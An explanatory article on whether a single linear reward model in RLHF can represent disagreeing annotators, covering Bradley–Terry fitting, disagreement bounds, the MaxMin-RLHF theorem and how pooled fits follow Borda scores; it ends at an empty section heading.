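# Can one linear reward model represent annotators who disagree?

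## One reward function and many annotators

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Annotators compare two or more responses to the same prompt and choose the best one. Developers then fit a reward model, a function that gives any response a single number, so that chosen responses tend to score above rejected ones, and they train the language model to write responses that score well. Developers don't have to specify what a good response is, but the method combines many people's choices into one scale, and people often want different things from a language model. How much of this variation a single scale can preserve is partly a mathematical question, and much of the mathematics concerns the simplest kind of reward, a weighted sum of features.

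### From many choices to one score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of RLHF that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. For each of some 33,000 prompts, an annotator then ranked between four and nine responses; a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise choices. The team trained a reward model on these choices, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scored more highly. A penalty kept the language model close to its starting point.

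Ouyang and colleagues (2022) pooled all their annotators' answers into one dataset and fitted one reward model to it, although any two annotators from the training group agreed only about 73 per cent of the time. They wrote that the procedure aligned the model to "a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and researchers, and not to human values at large. Post-training has changed a lot since then, but fitted rewards are still in use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, takes its RLHF reward from a publicly available model instead of collecting new human labels. It also notes that the scores of such models are unbounded and noisy, so a higher score does not always mean a better response.

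The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If a reward gives items A and B the scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, the model puts the chance that an annotator prefers A at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

Two items with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A gap of 0.41 gives the higher-scored item a 60 per cent chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 per cent. The probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Fitting the reward means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In training, each comparison contributes a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. That loss is about 0.69 when the two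 scores tie, and it approaches zero as the chosen item's score rises further above the other's.

The last step, training the model on the fitted reward, can considerably amplify a majority preference. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), describes this step as maximizing average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, with a number $\beta$ that grows as the penalty weakens. The ideal solution weights each response's starting probability by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the response's reward. If A and B start out equally likely and 60 per cent of annotators prefer A, the fitted reward for A is 0.41 higher than for B. The trained model then produces A 60 per cent of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 98 per cent of the time with $\beta = 10$. The whole difference comes from $\beta$, a training setting that the developer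 chooses.

### Rewards that add up features

A linear reward describes each item by a list of numbers, its features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and scores it with one fixed set of weights:

$$r(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_d x_d = \langle w, x \rangle.$$

This is closer to real reward models than it may look. To predict the next word, a language model first converts the text so far into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Ouyang and colleagues made their reward model by removing the layer that turns this list into word predictions and training the rest to output one number. Lambert describes the default design as a language model with a small linear head on its final hidden state, which is this embedding. The head multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. If developers freeze everything below the head, training can change only these weights,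 and the reward is linear in the embedding.

Practitioners often train the embedding along with the linear head. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, fix the embedding for the sake of the theory and note in a footnote that InstructGPT can train it further. Halpern and colleagues likewise treat the linear model as a convenient special case. After training, a reward model with a linear head is still a weighted sum of its final features, so limits on the orderings that a weighted sum can produce apply to it. Results about how fitting treats people who disagree are less certain to apply, because the features change during the fit.

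Other designs differ more from the description. The reward model in *OR Else* (2026) takes 2,048 features from a frozen language model, but its trainable head has a nonlinear hidden layer, so the score is not a weighted sum of those features. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) trains a model to read two responses together and output a preference between −2 and +2, so it doesn't need a separate score for each. Its training target is still the mean of the annotators' votes.

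A reward model can score responses that no annotator has seen because it uses their features. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) distinguishes classical Bradley–Terry estimation, which works with the items' utilities directly, from Bradley–Terry regression, which predicts scores from the items' representations. Modern reward models use regression. Their scores are therefore not independent, because changing one weight changes the score of every item that has the corresponding feature.

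### What a comparison depends on

Subtracting one linear score from another gives

$$r(A) - r(B) = \langle w, x_A - x_B \rangle.$$

The list $x_A - x_B$ is the pair's difference vector. The reward ranks the two items only by the weighted sum of this vector's entries, putting A first if the sum is positive and B first if it is negative.

The same formula can describe a person's preferences. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), for instance, gives each type of person their own weights over a shared set of features. These weights are the person's preference vector. If the features are detail and caution, and A has the values (3, 1) and B has (1, 2), the difference vector is (2, −1). An annotator who weights the features equally gets 2 − 1 = 1 and prefers A. An annotator who gives caution three times the weight of detail gets 2 − 3 = −1 and prefers B.

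Two responses on another subject might have features (8, 4) and (6, 5). Their difference is again (2, −1), so the linear model predicts the same choice from each annotator as before. No preference vector over these two features can represent someone who wants caution in medical answers and detail in recipes. Adding a feature for the topic would not help, because both responses to a medical prompt have the same value for it, which cancels in the subtraction. The model would need a separate feature such as "caution in a medical answer".

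Multiplying all the weights by a positive number doesn't change any ranking, as Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) note in *The End Justifies the Mean* when they fix every vector's length at one. But under the Bradley–Terry model, a longer vector makes the option with the higher reward more likely to be chosen. For example, doubling the weights raises a 60 per cent chance of choosing that option to 69 per cent.

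*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) describes this geometrically. For each pair of items A and B, the plane at right angles to their difference vector separates the weights that rank A first from those that rank B first. A ranking of many items is feasible if some region of weights lies on the required side of every such plane.

Many rankings are not feasible. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the smallest example. Three items have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2, so a weight $w$ gives them the scores 0, $w$ and $2w$. A positive weight ranks them 2, 1, 0, and a negative weight ranks them 0, 1, 2. No weight produces the other four possible rankings, which put the middle item first or last. If the feature is length, no weight describes an annotator who likes medium-length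 answers best, which is not an unusual preference. Adding the square of the length as a second feature, with values 0, 1 and 4, solves the problem in this example. Weights of 2.2 on length and −1 on its square give scores of 0, 1.2 and 0.4, so the medium answer ranks first.

The share of rankings that a linear model can produce shrinks as items are added. With two features, rotating the weights through a full circle swaps the order of each pair of items twice. Ten items make 45 pairs, so at most 90 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings are feasible. A reward model with 2,048 features can usually produce any ranking of nine responses to one prompt. The limit matters across prompts, where the same weights have to fit tens of thousands of comparisons.

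### What "represent" can mean

Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer A to B. We might want a reward to reproduce that share, and a Bradley–Terry reward does so if it scores A 0.41 higher than B. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a collection of rewards. Its standard is that, on every pair, the proportion of rewards that favour an item should equal the proportion of annotators who do. A single reward that developers use only to rank items cannot meet this standard when annotators disagree about a pair, because the proportion of rewards favouring A is then either 0 or 100 per cent.

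We could also require the ordering to be acceptable to each group. When annotators disagree about a single pair, any ordering goes against some of them, so this requirement makes sense only over many pairs. Baharav and colleagues formalize it as individual proportionality, under which a type of annotator who makes up 40 per cent of the population, for example, should agree with at least 40 per cent of the pairwise orderings. A much weaker requirement is that the reward respect unanimous preferences, and Ge and colleagues proved that a fitted linear reward can fail even that.

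The aim can also be to make people better off on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assign each user a utility between 0 and 1 for each item and judge a method by the average utility it achieves. Distortion is their worst-case measure of the loss. Average utility depends on how strongly people feel, which a count of choices leaves out. Suppose the 60 per cent who prefer A value it at 0.6 and B at 0.5, while the other 40 per cent value A at 0.1 and B at 0.9. Average utility is then 0.40 for A and 0.66 for B. A reward function that scores A higher matches the majority's preference but favours the item with lower average utility.

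*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical case of the same kind. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which benefits most users slightly but greatly harms the students who needed the information.

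### Who the 60 per cent are

A Bradley–Terry reward can match a 60 per cent share exactly without showing who holds which view. Siththaranjan and colleagues call an annotator's identity "hidden context" because it affects the answers, but developers combine the answers anonymously and the reward model never receives it. For example, everybody in one population might be close to indifferent and pick A six times in ten, while in another population 60 per cent always pick A and 40 per cent always pick B. If each person answers once, the two populations produce the same data and the same fitted reward.

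Asking everyone the same question twice would separate nearly indifferent people from firm believers. If the two answers are independent, the nearly indifferent repeat themselves only 52 per cent of the time, while firm believers always do. The survey by Halpern and colleagues reports more generally that one comparison per annotator is not enough to distinguish universal indifference from an even split between strongly opposed camps, but that two per annotator are enough to identify the mix of types under mild conditions. If the data record only the share of annotators who chose each answer, and not who chose it, infinitely many mixtures of annotators fit equally well. Either noise or settled disagreement could likewise produce the 73 per cent agreement among the InstructGPT annotators.

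So a pooled fit, which fits one reward to everyone's comparisons together, involves a choice about how to combine people's preferences, whether or not its designers intended it. In economists' terms, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the logistic choice model becomes a social-choice assumption as soon as the annotators differ.

### Majorities, Borda scores and batches

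Theorists describe these combinations in terms of voting. Suppose 20 per cent of annotators rank three items A, B, C, 40 per cent rank them C, A, B and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. Then 60 per cent prefer A to B and 60 per cent prefer B to C. A Bradley–Terry reward that reproduced both shares would have to predict that 69 per cent prefer A to C, but only 20 per cent do. No single set of scores can reproduce all three shares, whatever features the model uses.

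The majority relation records, for each pair, which item more than half the annotators prefer. Here it runs in a circle: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. An item's Borda score is its average share of wins against the other items, which comes to 60 per cent for C, 50 for B and 40 for A. The majority relation ignores the size of a win. The Borda score counts it, but then depends on which other items are in the comparison. A batch is a set of items that somebody ranks or chooses among at one time, like the four to nine responses in front of an InstructGPT annotator. (Programmers also use the word for a chunk of training data, which is something else.)

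Evidence about what a linear reward can represent comes partly from theorems. A theorem covers every population that meets its assumptions, and some theorems give guarantees that no dataset could. Many of the discouraging ones rely on a single constructed case, which proves that a failure is possible but not how often it happens. To estimate how often, researchers fit preference vectors to real people's choices and test the candidate rules on them. Baharav and colleagues did this with three datasets and found the rules nearly indistinguishable until they selected the data for greater disagreement. Because these vectors come from a linear fit, they cannot capture a preference that the features leave out. Records in which several annotators judge the same pair don't depend on a linear fit, though a split verdict may reflect carelessness as easily as different values. Experiments that train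 more than one reward are the most direct test of whether giving up the single reward helps, and their results depend on whether the experimenters measured shares, acceptability or average utility.

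## Measuring disagreement between preference vectors, and the bounds it puts on any single reward

The further apart annotators' preferences are, the more often a single reward has to go against them. The simplest measure of this distance is the pairwise disagreement rate, the share of item pairs that two preference vectors rank in opposite orders. The rate depends on the distribution of pairs, such as the response pairs in a training set, so the same two people can have a high rate on one set and a low rate on another.

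### From angles to disagreement rates

If difference vectors are equally likely to point in every direction, the disagreement rate depends only on the angle between the two preference vectors. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, derived the formula for this rate while studying a proposal to average the preference vectors of people who had answered dilemmas about self-driving cars. They assume that items are drawn independently from a spherically symmetric distribution, one that looks the same after any rotation, so the difference between two items is also spherically symmetric.

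Take two annotators whose vectors $u$ and $v$ are an angle $\theta$ apart. The first annotator's choice depends on which side of the plane at right angles to $u$ the difference vector falls. The second annotator's choice depends in the same way on the plane at right angles to $v$. These planes cross at the angle $\theta$ and cut the space into four wedges. The annotators agree in two opposite wedges and disagree in the other two, each of which has the angle $\theta$. The double wedge of disagreement therefore takes up $2\theta$ out of 360 degrees, and

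$$\text{disagreement rate} = \frac{\theta}{180^\circ}.$$

The number of features doesn't affect the disagreement rate, because each choice depends only on the part of the difference vector that lies in the plane containing $u$ and $v$, and that part is also equally likely to point in any direction. Two people whose vectors are 18 degrees apart disagree on 10 per cent of pairs, rising to a third at 60 degrees and half at 90 degrees. In the three datasets that Baharav and colleagues analysed, the average angle between two people's vectors ranged from 21 to 62 degrees, which the formula converts to disagreement on 12 to 34 per cent of pairs.

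Real items are rarely distributed with spherical symmetry. Population percentiles of independent features don't strictly satisfy the assumption either, although Baharav and colleagues defend it by saying they do. Percentiles of two independent features fill a square evenly, and a square looks different after a turn of 45 degrees. But the error can be small. The weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5) are 21.8 degrees apart, so the formula gives a disagreement rate of 12.1 per cent. For items spread evenly over the square, the exact rate is 12.2 per cent.

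Correlation between features can matter much more. Suppose that the difference vectors come from stretching a spherically symmetric distribution, as they do if they follow any normal distribution centred on zero. Let $\Sigma$ be their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Applying the stretch to the preference vectors instead of the items restores the symmetry, and the wedge argument then works with an adjusted angle:

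$$\cos\theta_\Sigma = \frac{u^\top \Sigma\, v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma\, u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma\, v}}.$$

The right-hand side is the correlation, across pairs, between the two annotators' score differences. Suppose one annotator cares only about detail and another only about caution. Their vectors are at right angles, so if the two features are uncorrelated, the annotators disagree on half of all pairs. If detailed answers also tend to be cautious, with a correlation of 0.8, the adjusted angle is 37 degrees and they disagree on about 20 per cent. With a correlation of −0.8, they disagree on about 80 per cent, even though neither annotator's values have changed.

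The adjusted angle also doesn't depend on the features' units. If developers record the second feature in a unit ten times smaller, its values become ten times larger and its weights ten times smaller, so the weight vectors (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5) become (0.7, 0.03) and (0.5, 0.05). Each annotator still ranks every item as before, but the ordinary angle between the vectors falls from 22 degrees to 3. The ordinary angle is therefore a poor measure of disagreement unless the features have comparable scales.

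### A floor and a ceiling on the error

Disagreement rates obey the triangle inequality, whatever the distribution of pairs. If $u$ and $w$ put a pair in different orders, any third vector $v$ must differ from one of them, because a pair has only two possible orders. Over all pairs,

$$\mathrm{dis}(u, w) \le \mathrm{dis}(u, v) + \mathrm{dis}(v, w).$$

Let $D$ be the average disagreement rate between two annotators drawn independently at random. Let $v$ now be any reward, and let its error be its average disagreement with a random annotator. The left side of the inequality averages to $D$, and each term on the right averages to the reward's error, so every single reward has an error of at least $D/2$. This bound holds for any scoring function, including a neural network that reads the whole text, because the argument only requires the reward to give each pair one order.

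The upper bound comes from using a randomly chosen annotator's vector as the reward. Its disagreement with a second random annotator is, on average, exactly $D$. At least one annotator's vector must do at least as well as this average, so some linear reward has an error of at most $D$. Together with the lower bound, this puts the error of the best linear reward between $D/2$ and $D$.

InstructGPT's annotators disagreed with each other on 27 per cent of pairs. If all of that disagreement came from settled preferences, any single reward would contradict a randomly chosen annotator on at least about 13 per cent of pairs.

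If a share $p$ of annotators prefer A to B, two random annotators disagree about the pair with probability $2p(1-p)$. A reward that sides with the majority contradicts a share $\min(p, 1-p)$ of annotators, and no reward can do better on that pair.

| Share preferring A | Chance that two random annotators disagree | Unavoidable error | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
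| 60% | 48% | 40% | 8 |
| 75% | 37.5% | 25% | 12.5 |
| 90% | 18% | 10% | 8 |
| 99% | 2% | 1% | 1 |

On any pair, the chance of disagreement is at most twice the unavoidable error, and the same is true of their averages over all pairs. The best linear reward has an error of at most $D$, the average chance of disagreement, so requiring the reward to be linear at most doubles the unavoidable error. The error comes close to doubling only when annotators nearly always agree, and then both errors are very small. The largest possible difference between the two errors is 12.5 percentage points, when every pair splits 75 to 25. When every pair splits 60 to 40, a linear reward can raise the error from the unavoidable 40 per cent to at most 48 per cent.

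Some of the extra error may have nothing to do with linearity. In the circular majority of the previous section, 60 per cent prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer B to C and 80 per cent prefer C to A, so $D$ is 43 per cent. Siding with the majority on each pair would give an error of 33 per cent, but no ranking can match all three majorities. The best rankings, B, C, A and C, A, B, have an error of 40 per cent. A nonlinear reward would also have those 7 points of extra error, since it too has to put the three items in order.

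The upper bound depends on two assumptions about the annotators. First, each person's preferences must be linear in the features that the reward uses, or a linear reward may be unable to reproduce that person's ranking. For example, if all annotators prefer the medium-length answer, as in the previous section, and agree on the order of the other two, $D$ is zero, but every linear reward based on length alone gets at least one of the three pairs wrong. Second, people must answer without noise. If they sometimes choose at random, their own vectors don't reproduce their answers, and the error of the best linear reward can exceed the disagreement in the data. The lower bound still holds for the recorded answers even if both assumptions fail.

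A reward with a low error can still be unfair. Suppose that 60 per cent of annotators share one vector and 40 per cent share another, 120 degrees away, so that the two groups disagree on two thirds of pairs. The majority's vector has the lowest possible error, 27 per cent, but it contradicts the minority on every disputed pair. A vector halfway between the groups has an error of 33 per cent and contradicts each group equally often.

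### The same bounds for rankings

These bounds are standard in rank aggregation, the problem of combining several rankings into one. John Kemeny's 1959 method, the best known, chooses the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the inputs. *Beyond Kemeny Medians* (Clémençon and Irurozki, 2026) states that the smallest average distance from one ranking to a random member of the population is at least half the average distance between two random members, and at most that full average. *Ranking Median Regression* (Clémençon, Korba and Sibony, 2017) had already pointed out the practical advantage of using the average distance between two random members, which researchers can estimate from the data without first finding the best ranking.

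That advantage is considerable, because finding the best ranking is computationally hard. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (2026) proves this even for three input rankings. It also splits the total disagreement into the sum of the minority counts over all pairs, which no ranking can avoid, and a remainder that depends on the ranking. Clémençon and colleagues note that the remainder is zero for the best ranking if majority preferences never form a cycle.

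The Pick-A-Perm algorithm chooses one of the input rankings at random. *Efficient Dynamic Rank Aggregation* (2025) credits Ailon and colleagues (2008) with the result that its expected total disagreement is at most twice the minimum. For the sum of squared distances, the factor rises to 4, according to *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (2024). *Multiclass MinMax Rank Aggregation* (2017) proves the factor of 2 for any pseudometric, a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality but can be zero between two different objects. The pairwise disagreement rate is a pseudometric on preference vectors, so the factor of 2 applies to them too.

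Using one annotator's preference vector as the reward would be a poor way to build a reward model. *Multiclass MinMax Rank Aggregation* reports that choosing an input ranking typically works very badly in practice, and objects that the result is simply one participant's opinion. The ceiling of $D$ is evidence that a fairly good linear reward exists, but developers still have to find a better one.

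A population with distinct groups may need more than one ranking. Clémençon and Irurozki argue that a single ranking is often far too crude a summary, so they divide the population's rankings into regions, each with its own consensus. The average disagreement within each region determines the error. If 60 per cent of people hold one ranking and 40 per cent hold its exact reverse, the best single ranking has an error of 40 per cent, while using both rankings leaves no error.

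### When rare disagreements are costly

Disagreement rates count every pair equally, however much the annotator cares about it. If difference vectors are spherically symmetric, most disagreements between similar vectors are over pairs with small utility gaps. When the reward is used to choose between two items, an annotator whose vector is at an angle $\theta$ from the reward's loses, on average, a fraction $(1-\cos\theta)/2$ of the average utility gap. This follows from symmetry, because the part of the annotator's vector along the reward's vector contributes $\cos\theta$ of the average gap and the part at right angles averages out. At 22 degrees, the disagreement rate is 12 per cent, but the loss is only about 4 per cent of the gap.

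The loss on a particular pair can be much larger. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study how to learn one person's decision rule from that person's comparisons, and they calculate the worst loss that the learned weights can cause. Every feature lies between 0 and 1, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so utility also runs from 0 to 1. If $\omega^*$ is the person's true vector and $\hat\omega$ the learned one, the worst loss is the solution of a linear programme, an optimization problem in which both the objective and the constraints are linear:

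$$\max_{\delta \in [-1,1]^d} \langle \omega^*, \delta \rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle \hat\omega, \delta \rangle \le 0.$$

The programme searches over all possible difference vectors $\delta$ between the item the person would choose and the item the learned rule chooses. The constraint is that the learned rule doesn't prefer the person's choice, and the objective is the utility the person loses. The same calculation works for a shared reward if $\omega^*$ is one annotator's vector and $\hat\omega$ is the reward's.

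For an annotator with weights (0.7, 0.3) and a reward with weights (0.5, 0.5), the worst difference vector is (1, −1), as when item A has features (1, 0) and item B has features (0, 1). The reward scores both items at 0.5, so the slightest change in B's favour ranks B higher. The annotator values A at 0.7 and B at 0.3, so choosing B loses 0.4, or 40 per cent of the full utility range. Yet the two weight vectors are only 22 degrees apart and rank 88 per cent of pairs the same way.

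The worst loss is at most the total absolute error in the weights. This is because $\langle \hat\omega, \delta \rangle$ is zero or negative, so the loss is at most $\langle \omega^* - \hat\omega, \delta \rangle$, and every entry of $\delta$ is between -1 and 1. In the example, each weight is off by 0.2, for a total of 0.4, which equals the worst loss. For a reward that ranks well on average but has to be safe in unusual cases, errors in the individual weights are therefore more informative than the disagreement rate.

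Flanigan and Si found a similar contrast between average and worst-case loss in simulations. A learner estimated a simulated person's weights on five features from forced comparisons. When torn or indifferent, the person answered by flipping a coin, by following their most important feature or by favouring candidates who resembled them, but the learner assumed that the answers followed the Bradley–Terry model. The learned rule then chose among five candidates. Its average loss was between 0.5 and 2.6 per cent of the typical utility range. Its worst-case loss, averaged over 40 sets of true weights, was between 17 and 39 per cent of the maximum range.

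The worst case assumes that an item pair such as (1, 0) and (0, 1) can occur. Such pairs may be very rare if detail and caution are strongly correlated across the responses a model writes. But the pairs in the training data aren't enough to tell how often they will occur, because reinforcement learning changes which responses the model produces.

### Predicting answers without recovering weights

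A learner can predict every comparison correctly and still have the wrong weights. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) treat predicting a person's preference on new pairs from the same distribution and recovering the weights behind it as separate goals. They again assume non-negative weights that add up to 1.

With noiseless answers, the number of comparisons a learner needs to predict choices grows in proportion to the number of features and in inverse proportion to the allowed error. But recovering the weights can be impossible, however many comparisons the learner sees. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik prove this with a distribution in which one item of each pair is better on every feature. Everyone with non-negative weights picks that item, so the answers carry no information about the weights. Someone who cares only about detail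 and someone who cares only about caution have a disagreement rate of zero on these pairs. If a learner confuses the two and then faces a pair that trades detail against caution, its worst-case loss is the entire utility range.

Noise can make prediction exponentially harder as the allowed error shrinks, because a distribution may contain only nearly tied pairs, whose answers are almost random. But Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik show that prediction remains efficient under standard noise models, including Bradley–Terry, when the distribution is sufficiently spread out.

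Bradley–Terry noise can help recover the weights. Noiseless answers show only which item a person prefers, while the frequency of noisy answers also shows by how much. Even when one item is better on every feature, people choose it more often when the gap in utility is larger. Zhu and colleagues showed that maximum likelihood recovers the weights with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. They measure this error through $\Sigma$, the same matrix that adjusts the angle for correlated features, so an error in a direction in which the items hardly vary adds little to the total. For the estimated weights themselves to be close to the true ones, the difference vectors must vary appreciably in every direction.

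A learner that can choose its questions does much better. Without noise, it can ask about pairs that roughly halve the range of possible weights, so with $m$ features it needs on the order of $m \log(\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon)$ questions to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. With noise, it repeats each question and takes the majority answer. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik argue that RLHF resembles this setting because developers select the pairs they show to annotators. This overstates the resemblance, because their method must be able to construct items with almost any feature difference. Writing two sensible responses whose embeddings differ in a prescribed direction is much harder than choosing among responses that a model has already written.

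Researchers can avoid part of this problem by measuring disagreement with $D$ instead of an angle. They can estimate $D$ from different people's answers to the same pairs, without the weights they would need to calculate an angle. However, $D$ describes only those pairs.

### The MaxMin-RLHF theorem

The bound of $D/2$ applies to any single reward but concerns only the ordering of pairs. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove what they call an impossibility theorem about how much a group loses when developers train a language model on the usual pooled reward.

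One way to measure the diversity between two groups of annotators is the total variation distance between their choice probabilities. For a single pair of responses, A and B, this is the absolute difference between the shares of each group that prefer A. If 90 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other prefer A, the diversity is 0.6. The diversity can be positive even when most people in both groups prefer the same response. For example, it is 0.3 if the shares are 90 and 60 per cent.

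The loss for a group $u$, which they call the alignment gap, compares two models by the group's own reward minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. One model is the best possible for group $u$, and the other is the best possible for the pooled reward. The theorem as printed says that

$$\text{gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{64\,\tau^2 L}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{B^2}.$$

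Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the population, and $\varepsilon$ is its distinctiveness, defined as the diversity between $u$ and some reference group $j$ minus the largest diversity between $j$ and any group other than $u$. $B$ is an upper limit on the length of the feature vectors, and $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, and it is zero if some combination of features is missing from the data. The strength of the drift penalty is $\tau$, the inverse of $\beta$ in the previous section. $L$ is $1/c$, where $c$ is the smallest probability that the models give to any response.

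The proof assumes linear rewards, Bradley–Terry choices within each group, unlimited data and a positive $c$. It also assumes that a single group is the most distant, which makes $\varepsilon$ positive, and that the pooled reward exactly reproduces the population's average choice probabilities.

When there are two groups, the factor $\varepsilon(1-\eta_u)$ is the gap between the pooled preference probability and group $u$'s own. Suppose that 10 per cent of a minority and 90 per cent of a majority prefer A, and that the minority makes up a fifth of the population. Overall, 74 per cent prefer A, which is 64 percentage points more than in the minority. That gap equals the diversity, 0.8, multiplied by the majority's share of the population, also 0.8. The smaller or more distinctive a group is, the further the pooled probabilities are from its own.

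The printed bound is too strong. Chakraborty and colleagues first show that the distance between the pooled weights and the group's weights is at least $\varepsilon(1-\eta_u)/4B$. The gap depends on the square of this distance, but the last step of the proof squares only the $4B$. The numerator should be $\varepsilon^2(1-\eta_u)^2$. The mistake shows up with two equal groups whose weights are $tv$ and $-tv$. Their pooled weights are zero, and for small $t$, halving $t$ halves $\varepsilon$ but cuts the gap to about a quarter, so no bound proportional to $\varepsilon$ can hold for groups that nearly agree. The proof also drops a normalizing term when it converts rewards into models, so the constant in front is doubtful too.

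Even a corrected bound would give little information about the size of the loss in a language model. The bound is proportional to $c$, and a model gives most long responses a tiny probability. If each of 100 words has a probability of one in ten, the whole response has a probability of $10^{-100}$. The theorem supports the claim that a distinctive group loses something. The loss may be large, but the theorem does not come close to proving that it is.

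It is also uninformative for some very divided populations. If three groups are all equally far from one another, no group is uniquely the most distant, so $\varepsilon$ is zero and the bound disappears. The floor of $D/2$ still applies.

The assumption about the pooled reward is the hardest to defend, because a mixture of groups that each follow the Bradley–Terry model doesn't usually follow it. Suppose there is one feature, and two groups of equal size give it weights of 1 and 3. When two items differ by 1 on this feature, 84 per cent of all annotators choose the item with the higher value, which corresponds to a single weight of 1.67. When the items differ by 2, 94 per cent do, which corresponds to a weight of 1.37. No single weight reproduces both shares, even with unlimited data, so the fitted weight depends on how often each kind of pair appears in the training set.

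## What a pooled fit learns from people who disagree

No single Bradley–Terry reward reproduces every choice of a mixed population, so a pooled fit must get some of the shares wrong. The loss that training minimizes determines which ones. This is easiest to work out for a reward that can give each item any score, and the linear case builds on that result.

### Fitted scores follow Borda scores

Suppose a developer has unlimited comparisons, with every pair of items equally common. Let $p(A, C)$ be the share of annotators who prefer A to C. At the best fit, no small change in A's score lowers the loss, which for the Bradley–Terry model means that

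$$\sum_{C \ne A} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(C))}} = \sum_{C \ne A} p(A, C).$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for A against the other items, and the right side is A's actual number. The fit gets every item's total right, even when it gets the individual pairs wrong.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use this condition to prove that the fitted scores rank items by Borda score. Adding one half to both sides, as if each item also tied with itself, makes the left side the same increasing function of the item's score for every item. An item with more wins must therefore have a higher score.

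In the circular majority of the first section, the fit follows the Borda order and gives C, B and A scores of about 0.27, 0 and −0.27. It predicts that 57 per cent prefer C to B and the same share prefer B to A, but the true share is 40 per cent for each. This order, C, B, A, goes against the majority on two of the three pairs, and no annotator holds it.

The Borda order can also differ from the order by average utility when majorities don't form a cycle. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three groups:

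| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda score | 60% | 65% | 25% |

A has by far the highest average utility, and 60 per cent of people prefer it to each of the others. The fit still puts B first, because 90 per cent prefer B to C and only 60 per cent prefer A to C. A Borda score is in effect the average of an item's percentile in each person's own ranking, so it would be the same if the first group valued A at 4 instead of 10.

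Without C in the data, the fit would put A first. More generally, when A and B are equally common, A comes first as long as C makes up less than a quarter of the items annotators see. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, stress this dependence on sampling, which remains even with unlimited data. They prove the same Borda result for direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In one of their examples, raising the frequency of a third response from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the order of the other two.

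One study used answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions to estimate how much each political group liked each option. Sampling the options differently changed the Borda order for 306 questions and the top option for 136. In half of the 306, moving less than 23 per cent of the sampling probability was enough to change the order. These figures are only suggestive, since a respondent who is "not at all likely" to buy an electric car is describing a plan rather than choosing an answer for everyone else to receive. In RLHF, the alternatives usually come from the language model itself, so the responses it tends to generate affect how the fitted reward ranks any two responses.

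In another of their examples, one third of people strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average utility, but the medium summary has the highest Borda score. Its advantage depends on how noisy the answers are. With the example's utilities and Bradley–Terry answers, it wins only 50.3 per cent of its comparisons, but it would win 67 per cent if people always chose the summary they preferred.

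Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, except for some unusual distributions, the two orders match if people's departures from the average utility are independent from item to item and have the same distribution for every item. People with different preference vectors don't meet this condition. Someone who gives caution more weight than average departs from the average on every cautious response, and most on the most cautious ones.

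Developers could use a different rule without collecting new data. If they train a model to predict the share $p(A, B)$ for every pair, they can apply any voting rule that needs only those shares, such as Copeland's rule, which counts how many other items each item beats by majority. But Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, among rules that award points for each position in a person's ranking, only Borda can be computed from these shares.

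### The linear fit averages people's directions

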